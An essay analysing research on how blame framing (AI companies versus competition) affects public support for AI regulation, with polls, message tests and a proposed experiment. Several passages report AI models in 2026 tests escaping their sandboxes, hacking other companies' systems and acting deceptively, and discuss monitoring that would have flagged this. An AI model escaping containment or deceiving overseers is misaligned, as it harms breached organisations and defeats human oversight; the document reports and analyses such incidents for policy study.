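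Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

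The talks should make it easier to argue for joint limits, because campaigners can now point to something China and the US have agreed on. But a dialogue and a hotline don't limit anyone's AI development, and some people may conclude that their leaders are already dealing with the problem. If either country is caught ignoring the military agreement, it will also be much easier to portray that country as the villain in the race, as with the broken treaty in Tingley and Tomz's experiment.

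### Inevitability, and the race between companies

Some messages go further and present AI as unstoppable. Countries and companies in a race could agree to stop, but an agreement would be pointless if the technology were coming whatever they did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where people from the industry often claimed that AI could not be stopped. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same idea to argue that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible.

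The analysis shows that such claims were part of the debate, but Blumenthal may have doubted that a pause was possible before he heard them. It also does not cover public opinion. Someone might think that nobody can pause AI and still want strict rules on how companies sell it, so an inevitability message could make people more fatalistic about AI without lowering their support for regulation.

No 2025 or 2026 experiment seems to have compared a race or inevitability message with a neutral text and measured the effect on fatalism or support for regulation. The closest is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a study of 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the likelihood of four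 kinds of US-China cooperation. The scenario may have raised the estimates, but groups of about 21 people are far too small to establish that.

No experiment appears to compare a race between companies with a race between countries. People could respond to them very differently, because Congress can end a race between OpenAI and Google but not one with China. Ending that race would take either an agreement or a reason to think the US can safely slow down on its own.

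Companies can also cite the race between countries in reply to complaints about the race between companies. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica in 2018, he warned that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The scandal article that Culpepper and colleagues tested five years later did not include that reply, so their experiment cannot show how much of the new support for regulation would have remained if readers had seen it.

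## Whom people already blame when AI does harm

Before people read a message about AI companies or the race between them, they already have some idea of who is at fault when AI does harm. The FrameWorks Institute studied these ideas for its 2026 report on the social implications of AI, and calls one common way of thinking "Bad actors, not rigged systems".

Some people reason roughly that technology exists to make life easier, and that AI is more accurate and less biased than humans. If an AI system hurts someone, they think a tool that normally works has gone wrong, and the person using it seems the obvious one to blame. They don't blame the company that built the system or the market that rewarded it. They want someone to control the bad users, and see less need for government to regulate the industry.

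Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to the related habit of criticising individuals for using AI at all. They mention the fans who turned on Taylor Swift over her alleged use of AI in a music video, and argue that such criticism draws attention away from corporations and governments.

The FrameWorks Institute gives no figure for how many people blame users in this way. Its report builds on interviews it had written up by October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. It also found that people sometimes see AI as an independent force opposed to humankind. The same person can treat AI as a neutral tool in one conversation and a threat in the next.

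### What the institute's messages changed

The institute tested messages meant to change this thinking in three online surveys of 7,867 American adults, which it says it ran between July 2022 and March 2023. In each survey a control group read nothing, and every other group read one short message. The second survey had 12 messages and the third had 14, so each group had only about 225 people if the groups were equal in size. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the effect of any bank scandal article in *Banklash*.

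One message in the third survey, on human involvement, said that AI has no awareness or consciousness and that every AI system depends on a team of people who choose and clean the data, design the system, monitor it and interpret the results. Another version added that these people live in a biased society and that their biases end up in the AI.

According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, both versions reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4% and the other by about 6% compared with the control group. One effect was statistically significant (P < .05) and the other only marginally so (P < .10). Both versions had just stated that AI doesn't work without people, so the question mostly measured whether readers had taken that in.

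Two messages in the second survey explained that society produces the data AI learns from. Both began "AI is only as good as the data it's trained on" and said that biased data lead to biased results, which hurt Black, Brown and low-income communities most. One added that people also interpret the results in biased ways. The messages reduced belief that AI is unbiased by about 3% and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3% to 7%, depending on the message and the question. Two of these six effects were statistically significant and two were marginal.

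A third pair of messages compared AI to an echo, either of society's biases or of the interests of people in power. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by a statistically significant 6.5% among readers of the message about power, and by less than 2% among readers of the other. This hints that mentioning the powerful helps, but the institute did not report a test of one message against the other. It also published graphs only for messages it recommends, and with this many messages and questions, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

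All of these are effects on what people understand about AI. The surveys also measured support for regulatory proposals, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and how confident people were that government, corporations or society as a whole could reduce bias in AI. The institute has published no effects on either measure. It has also published no effects for two messages in the third survey that described a rigged system, one blaming the wealthy and powerful and the other blaming big corporations.

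FrameWorks Institute's advice to campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), states that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation, and that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear". The published evidence for the first claim comes from interviews in which people who had read about power then suggested solutions such as data transparency and better regulation of the industry. But the interviews had no control group, and people may tell interviewers what they think they want to hear.

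So the study does not establish that blaming users makes people want less regulation of companies. A British case suggests that the link is weak. Users of Grok, the AI tool of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been prompting it to digitally undress photos of women and, reportedly, children. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. But in YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*, 96% thought that AI firms should not be allowed to generate such images of children, and 87% said the same of images of adults. The poll did not ask who was to blame, but most respondents wanted limits on the tools even though users had prompted Grok to make the images.

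### The company comes first in Britain

In 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents.

| Most responsible | Share of Britons |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
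| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

People over 65 were more likely than others to blame the researchers or engineers (21%), but at least 55% of every age group blamed the company. Most respondents supported making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI (64%) and stricter regulation of testing (61%), while only 24% favoured self-regulation.

This looks like the opposite of the habit that the FrameWorks Institute describes. One possible reason is the date. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*|

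## Campaign messages that blame AI companies

When YouGov asked about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers, most Britons blamed the company that built the AI, so campaigners who attack AI companies may find people ready to agree. Several groups tested messages about AI in 2025 and 2026. Only some ran experiments, which measured votes rather than support for regulation. The others used polls, rankings and focus groups, which record how people react to a message but cannot show what effect it had.

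### What Americans already thought of the companies

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a December 2025 survey of 6,265 Americans by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. Given two descriptions of their country, 64% chose the one saying things are "rigged for the elite" and 26% chose the one saying things are mostly fair. The "rigged" description was chosen by 88% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 41% of people who had voted for Donald Trump.

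A second presentation, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), includes a January survey of about 5,000 people. Only 27% had at least some trust in technology companies to do the right thing when developing AI, and 69% agreed that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private companies.

This distrust did not extend to every technology company. In another survey from December 2025, 78% had a favourable opinion of Google and 19% an unfavourable one, although Google also builds powerful AI models. For OpenAI, the figures were 29% and 36%. 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion, so campaigners would have had to explain what it was before casting it as the villain.

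*Polling as Propaganda*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacks the first presentation, objecting that Blue Rose Research offered people false choices. One question asked whether government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits companies' profits, or help companies outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Helping workers won by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that nobody could choose both innovation and help for workers, so the result reveals little about what people would want from an actual policy.

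ITIF's complaint that the poll primed people with talk of a rigged economy is less convincing. The phrases it quotes come from the firm's commentary on the results, and nothing in the presentation suggests that respondents saw it. The question also let respondents answer that things are mostly fair.

### Adverts that attack corporations

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research also ran survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts. It measured how much each video increased support for Democrats and found that populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. It gives no figure for how much better they did.

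The example script uses a strong villain frame. It warns that within five years "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs", and that mega-corporations will "fire everyone, keep all the profits, and leave you with nothing" if politicians let them. It promises a guaranteed new job with income protected up to $250,000, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The script also calls the outcome "a choice", which might keep viewers from becoming fatalistic.

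ITIF's most serious objection is that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that mainstream research produces estimates nowhere near it. Blue Rose Research gives no source for the projection. Frightening people with an unsupported number is dishonest, and it also makes the test harder to interpret. If the advert won votes, viewers may have responded to the blame, to the forecast or to the promise of a job and a home. Testing a version with the same plan and an honest forecast, with and without the attack on corporations, would separate these effects.

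The presentation on data centres reports gains for individual messages, apparently in support for a Democratic candidate for governor.

| Message | Who is at fault | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make high-stakes decisions | Corporations "hiding behind algorithms" | 1.9 |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | Scammers | 1.7 |
| Protect artists whose work AI systems copy | Those who exploit human expression for "corporate profit" | 1.3 |
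| Make AI companies put children's safety first | Nobody directly | 1.3 |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centres | Trump, his donors and big companies | 0.6 |
| Oppose data centres that shift costs onto communities | Big technology companies | 0.6 |
| Use AI to warn people of extreme weather | Nobody | 0.4 |

The two messages that attacked big technology companies most directly were among the weakest, whereas populism did best in the video tests. Both messages were about data centres, and one also attacked Trump, so the subject or the partisanship may have weakened them. The strongest message also blamed corporations, but only in passing. Blue Rose Research concludes that voters respond more to guardrails that protect them than to abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption.

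These differences may also be too small to trust. If about half of people support the candidate, a study needs about 23,000 people per message to reliably distinguish a gain of 1.9 points from one of 0.6. Several thousand might be enough if the researchers know how each person meant to vote before seeing the message. Blue Rose Research does not give sample sizes or margins of error for these messages.

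Toscano and Stone of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, studied regulation more directly in a randomised experiment. They told each voter about one congressional candidate, a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for data centres' power supplies. Voters then said whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters.

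The experiment contained no accusation against any company, so a candidate can apparently benefit from a tough policy without blaming one. Blame might add to that benefit, but it would have little room to raise support for the policy itself, because about 80% of respondents in the same survey already wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Support for heavy fines depended on the harm, at 70% if an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 43% if it gave a student incorrect study help.

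### Warnings from executives and a real incident

Engagious tested warnings about AI from executives, who might seem ideal messengers because they know the technology and have a commercial interest in reassuring people about it. It held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script moved from current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

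In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment (a "sandbox"), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, because risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

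The incident probably helped, but the focus groups cannot show that it did. Engagious did not randomly assign anyone to a script, and the two scripts differed in other ways. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and the new claim scored much better. More details of the incident had also come out between the rounds. To isolate the incident's effect, Engagious would have had to show the two scripts to randomly assigned groups in the same week.

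The change between the rounds was also in belief in catastrophe rather than support for regulation. In July, participants had supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A frightening incident might still make the issue more salient to people who already agree with such policies, but Engagious does not report a measure of salience.

The August script did place some blame on the leading companies, presenting regulation as necessary because they were not taking safety seriously. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but disliked "more regulation" as an idea. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These worries come close to fatalism, although the same groups were receptive to the policies.

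### Messages that people rated or ranked

The unattributed quotations from Sacks and Hawley were two of five in Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 people. The researchers randomised only the order of the quotations.

| Speaker | Claim | Culprit | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | None | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs an elite | AI and a "rich and powerful elite" | 44% |
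| Sam Altman | AI will improve life by speeding up science | None | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must clear away red tape to help its companies win | Red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | None | 32% |

The pope assigned a duty to the people who build AI without accusing them of neglecting it, and his quotation drew more agreement than Hawley's attack. It isn't necessarily the better campaign message, because hardly anyone objects to moral discernment and a person can agree with the pope without seeing a need for a law. Hawley's quotation also combines several charges, including that AI undermines "our most cherished ideals", so someone who resents rich technology executives may still have disagreed with it.

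*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) came last.

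The themes differ in the kind of harm they describe, and a message on any of them could name a villain or not. A message about jobs, for example, can blame a greedy employer or competition between employers. The ranking therefore cannot show whether naming a culprit helps. Trippenbach and colleagues single out one message as a failure: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It mentions no company, so its only possible culprit is the AI itself. People chose it as the least persuasive so often that it lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

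A ranking also shows only which messages people prefer over others. The order could have been the same whether all 18 messages would have moved people to act or none would. People are also often poor judges of what will make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A villain might help by giving them someone else to hold responsible, but nobody tested that.

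The low ranking of existential risk may also be out of date. The survey took place in October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident, and the Engagious groups suggest that a concrete example can make such risks easier to believe.

### Trust in AI companies

A villain frame might increase support for regulation by making people trust companies less. The available studies of AI address only whether lower trust raises support, not whether blame lowers trust, and their findings conflict.

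*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. The researchers measured trust in AI companies by asking how far people trusted them, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its present and future versions. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in the technology, each extra standard deviation of trust in the companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development.

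When the researchers also controlled for how risky people thought AI was, the figure fell to 0.14. If trust makes people think AI is safer and therefore want less regulation, 0.14 leaves out part of trust's effect. But if people distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous, 0.27 overstates that effect. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation with these data.

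Even if the whole 0.27 were causal, lowering trust in AI companies would probably raise support for slowing down AI only slightly. If a message lowered trust by 0.2 SD (an invented figure), support would rise by 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05 SD. The bank scandal articles raised support for regulation by about three times as much. If a villain message about AI had an effect that large, it would have to work mainly in some other way, such as by making people angry or telling them something new.

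By contrast, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, found no significant link between trust and support. The results may differ because Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down, while *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked whether AI "requires regulation". Someone who trusts OpenAI could easily want rules for AI but object to a slowdown.

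The studies also covered different companies. "Technology companies" include Google, which Americans like much more than OpenAI. The seven-country study also compared people who saw similar risks in AI, and that adjustment halved the link in Bullock and colleagues' data. The seven-country study did find that people with high trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for having government, rather than firms, write AI rules. Trust may therefore have more to do with who people think should write the rules than with whether they want any.

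No participant in either study received a message that blamed a company, so neither study can show that blame lowers trust. Blue Rose Research and Engagious could have measured trust after people heard their test messages, but neither reports having done so.

### Costs of attacking the companies

One danger of blaming AI companies is a partisan split like the one that followed the collapse of FTX. A campaign can create such a split by tying the companies to one party, as Blue Rose Research's message about Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" does.

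Harris and Trump voters are less divided about AI companies than about whether the country is rigged. When Blue Rose Research asked whom people trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centres, only 26% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters picked big technology companies. When asked how to pay for protecting workers from AI, 47% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters chose a tax on the companies that profit most from it. Blaming AI companies might therefore appeal to more Republicans than saying the country is rigged.

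Blue Rose Research measured support for Democrats, so its tests could miss this problem. An advert could win votes for Democrats but turn Republicans against AI regulation by making it look like a Democratic cause. The advert would count as a success in the test even if it made a law harder to pass.

Messages that cast AI companies as villains could also lead people to dismiss those companies' genuine safety work. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 67% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and technology who said AI would not cause widespread job losses. It is reasonable to doubt such a convenient claim, but someone who thinks a company lies about everything has no reason to believe its safety tests, including those that reveal a danger in its own model.

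The conservatives in Engagious's July groups were already unconvinced by executives' warnings. Engagious doesn't establish why, but they may have distrusted the executives or found the warnings far-fetched. A campaign that portrays Altman as a reckless liar can't easily quote him as an authority on the dangers of AI. Accusing him of cutting short a particular safety test would do less damage to his credibility on other matters.

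The most serious possible harm is violence against the people named. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the 20-year-old suspect had travelled from Texas to kill him. The suspect then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found a document on him that called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Fortune (2026) reported that the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

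The suspect has pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026). New details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

Ellis and colleagues report that San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children.

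None of the studies described here links these events to campaign messages, and none of the message tests measured hostility towards named people. The document found on the suspect does not establish a link either. Its list of executives fits a villain frame, but a person can come to fear extinction from a message that blames nobody, such as a description of the AI race.

Survey experiments are also badly suited to detecting such a rare effect. Suppose a message moved one reader in 100,000 to violence. A test on 6,000 people would probably include no such reader, but a campaign that reached ten million people would move about 100 to violence. Measuring the average change in support for regulation would not reveal this risk.

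Even before there is proof, campaigners can take the precaution of criticising a company's decisions without presenting one executive as the embodiment of the danger, and they can leave out anything that helps people find him. This might not lose them much support. In the FrameWorks Institute's experiment on the rigged economy, the message that named billionaires did worse than the one that blamed large corporations in general.

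## One AI warning written three ways, and the experiment that would compare them

None of the campaign tests took a single AI incident and varied only its stated cause. The Hugging Face break-in would suit such a test because OpenAI has published a detailed account of its own failings and two of its rivals have reported similar incidents.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack. The models got around the controls that should have kept them offline, then broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards it uses on its public products. In late May, one of its teams had seen a model get online without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

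Here is a short warning about the incident in three versions. All three open with the same facts:

> In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI models could hack. The models escaped from the test and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had left off some safeguards it uses on its public products, and staff had noticed warning signs in May.

They all end with the same proposal:

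> Congress should require every company that builds advanced AI to monitor such tests, and should have independent inspectors check the safeguards first.

Only the 36 words in between differ.

| Version | Middle of the warning |
|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI is to blame. It knew how to make these tests safer and did not do so. It also had weeks to act on the warning signs. A more careful company would have prevented the break-in. |
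| Competition | Competition is to blame. AI companies race to build stronger models, and careful testing takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Almost any company in OpenAI's position would have done the same thing. |
| Combined | OpenAI acted badly because competition rewards companies that do so. It knew how to make these tests safer and did not. Careful testing takes time, though, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. |

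The proposal covers the tests themselves because a law requiring tests before release, a popular idea, would not have prevented harm that happened during a test. The warnings also avoid the phrase "went rogue", which the news report *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used, because it would give readers another culprit, the AI itself.

### Whether each warning is fair

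The company version is fair if OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with precautions it already knew how to take. OpenAI's account mostly supports this. The company had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

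OpenAI had a reason to relax some safeguards, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But monitoring would not have interfered with the test, and OpenAI now requires it for such tests of its stronger models. The warning would become unfair if it claimed that OpenAI's leaders knew the danger and went ahead anyway.

The claim about "a more careful company" is harder to defend if it means one of OpenAI's main rivals. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. These incidents don't excuse OpenAI, because a whole industry can be careless.

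The competition version is fair only if OpenAI left off the safeguards because of pressure from rivals, and most companies under that pressure would likely have done the same. OpenAI's account does not mention competition as a cause. The incidents at Anthropic and Google suggest a shared problem, and *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two researchers who warn that AI companies often run models internally without safeguards. But companies can share a bad habit because none of them expected models to behave this way. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner looks like an ordinary mistake.

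Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. That claim is about the industry in general and does not establish why OpenAI left these tests unmonitored. An internal message showing that OpenAI rejected the monitoring because it would delay a release would be much better evidence.

OpenAI's response supports both sides. It paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says brought significant costs and delays. So caution does cause delays, as the competition version claims. But OpenAI accepted them, at least after the incident had become public.

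AI companies also have an interest in blaming the race, because it makes one company's lapse look like everybody's problem. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for slower AI development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). An Associated Press article, Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), raised the question of what they had to gain. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, also drew a broader lesson after an OpenAI model breached his company, saying in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. But he was arguing for openness and did not blame competition.

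The combined version is the hardest to justify because it is true only if OpenAI acted badly and competition was the reason. A milder sentence, such as "competition gives companies little reason to be more careful", would be easier to defend. On the public evidence so far, the company version is the fairest of the three.

### What earlier experiments predict

| Version | Support for regulation | Trust in AI companies | Fatalism |
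|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Higher, as after the bank and Facebook scandals | Lower for OpenAI, but no experiment has tested this | Little change, as when FrameWorks Institute's message named companies |
| Competition | Slightly higher, as after FrameWorks Institute's message without villains | Smaller fall, because OpenAI looks more typical | Possibly higher, as in the focus groups on the rigged economy |
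| Combined | About as high as for the company version, as with the regulatory capture article | Lower, perhaps for the whole industry | Unclear |

The predictions about regulation have the most evidence behind them, but even that evidence applies only partly to the AI warning. The bank and Facebook experiments measured the combined effect of reporting a harm and assigning blame for it. The banks had also cheated their customers, which is likely to make people angrier than a company's failure to monitor a test.

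FrameWorks Institute's message without villains explained how campaign money buys influence, so its results are little evidence about how people would judge an AI race that nobody wanted. The rigged-economy article that Culpepper and colleagues tested did not persuade Americans, so they may also respond less to a structural story. The combined version may do worse than the regulatory capture article, because competition is a better excuse for a company than capture is.

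There is hardly any evidence on trust. When YouGov asked about similar incidents, 56% of Britons held the company most responsible. The company version would match what these people already believe, so the competition version may do more to change how much they blame the company.

Volmert and Lindholm explain that a structural story might increase fatalism because people who think of systems as huge and impossible to understand conclude that nobody can fix them. They advise campaigners to focus more on how a system is rigged than on who rigged it, and to propose a remedy on the same scale as the problem. The competition version partly follows this advice, because its rule would cover every American developer. But some readers will realise that Congress cannot send inspectors to a company in China, and may then find the remedy too small.

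### The missing experiment

The experiment needs at least four groups, one for each version of the warning and a control group that reads ordinary business news. News of the incident alone could change opinion, so a fifth group should read the facts and the proposal with 36 neutral words in the middle, for example about what Hugging Face does. Comparing this group with the control group would show the effect of the incident and the proposal, and comparing it with the three warning groups would show the added effect of blame.

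One text per group would not be enough, because one might be better written than the others. *Banklash*, by Culpepper and colleagues, cites Blumenau and Lauderdale's argument that researchers interested in a general type of message should test several examples of it. For each kind of blame, the researchers could write six texts, with two wordings for each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents. Covering three companies would also show whether a result depends on people's dislike of OpenAI. The researchers would have to check the facts again for each incident, since a charge that is fair to OpenAI may be unfair to Google. A small pilot could check whether readers notice who or what each text blames and find the texts equally believable.

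After reading, everyone would answer the same questions.

| Outcome | Possible question |
|---|---|
| A policy that restrains companies | Should independent inspectors check AI companies' safeguards before risky tests? |
| A policy that helps companies | Should government pay part of the cost of AI companies' safety work? |
| Punishment | Should government fine the company in the article? |
| Trust | How far do you trust this company to put safety first? What about other AI companies? |
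| Fatalism | How realistic is it to prevent incidents like this one? |
| Personal efficacy | How much difference can people like you make to how government regulates AI? |
| Issue salience | How important is regulating AI companies to you personally? |
| Willingness to act | Would you like to send a message to your representative now? |

If a villain frame makes people want a company to end up worse off, the company version should raise support for inspections and lower support for the subsidy. The policy questions should come before the questions about trust, because in the bailout experiment, just answering questions about companies' conduct lowered support for helping them.

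To measure general support for regulation, the researchers could adapt the four statements from the Facebook experiment, which Culpepper and colleagues offer for others to use. The wording should avoid negatives. *Banklash* originally had three statements containing the word "NOT", which seemed to confuse people, so it used only one in the third wave.

About four weeks later, the researchers would ask the same questions again without showing the warning. The Facebook experiment kept 72% of its participants between two surveys ten days apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, kept 93% between two surveys about four months apart (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

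### How many people it would take

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

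| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD, about the effect of a bank scandal article against the control article | About 700 | About 3,500 |
| 0.05 SD, a plausible difference between two kinds of blame | About 6,300 | About 31,400 |
| 0.026 SD, about the gap between the plain scandal and capture articles | About 23,000 | About 116,000 |

Detecting a difference one-third as large requires a sample nine times as large, so a study can easily be large enough to show that a warning works but far too small to show which warning works best.

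Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy for a survey experiment on AI. An experiment that split that many people into five groups could reliably detect differences of about 0.08 SD. With 31,324 participants, as in the climate megastudy, it could detect differences of about 0.05 SD.

Surveying people before they read anything would let the experiment use a smaller sample, because researchers could then adjust for their initial opinions. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment reduces the required sample by 0.6², or 36%, from about 6,300 per group to about 4,000. That correlation is realistic, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 between its two surveys for four questions about AI, though none was about regulation. A follow-up survey would require more people at the start.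 If only 72% return four weeks later, ending with 6,300 per group means starting with about 8,700.

Detecting an effect as small as 0.026 SD is probably not worth the money. If 65% of people support a policy, an effect of that size would raise support by about one percentage point. An effect of 0.05 SD would raise it by about two points, which could matter in a close vote.

If the researchers recruited only 700 people per group and found no difference between the company and competition versions, that would be weak evidence that the two work equally well. If the true difference were 0.05 SD, a study of this size would miss it about 85% of the time. Even if the measured difference were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.10 SD, so one version could still be much more effective than the other.

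To support a claim that two versions have equal effects, the researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.05 SD, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that distance of zero in either direction. With 6,300 people per group, the interval extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate, so an estimate close to zero would rule out a difference of 0.05 SD.

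### When most people already agree

An experiment on AI regulation also faces a ceiling problem, because a warning cannot persuade people who already agree with it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 Americans surveyed in February and March thought government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. The "too little" share was 68% in June and July, but the change was not significant.

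In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. A majority supported it each time, from 59% for having the federal government test the strongest models for national-security risks to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions covered different policies, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range.

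If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 SD would raise support from 50% to 56%, but from 78% to only 82%. The real gain could be even smaller if no warning would persuade the remaining opponents. A scale with several answers helps because it can record a move from "agree" to "strongly agree", but it becomes less useful when too many people choose the highest answer.

Questions that involve a trade-off leave more room for a frame to change people's answers. When the institute's poll offered a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with guardrails, 47% chose guardrails and 38% the ban. A question about inspections could similarly mention that they might raise prices or slow medical research. Policies that help companies can have the opposite problem. Only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, so a villain frame could hardly lower support. A subsidy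 for safety work would be a better policy to ask about if a pilot found that about half of people supported it.

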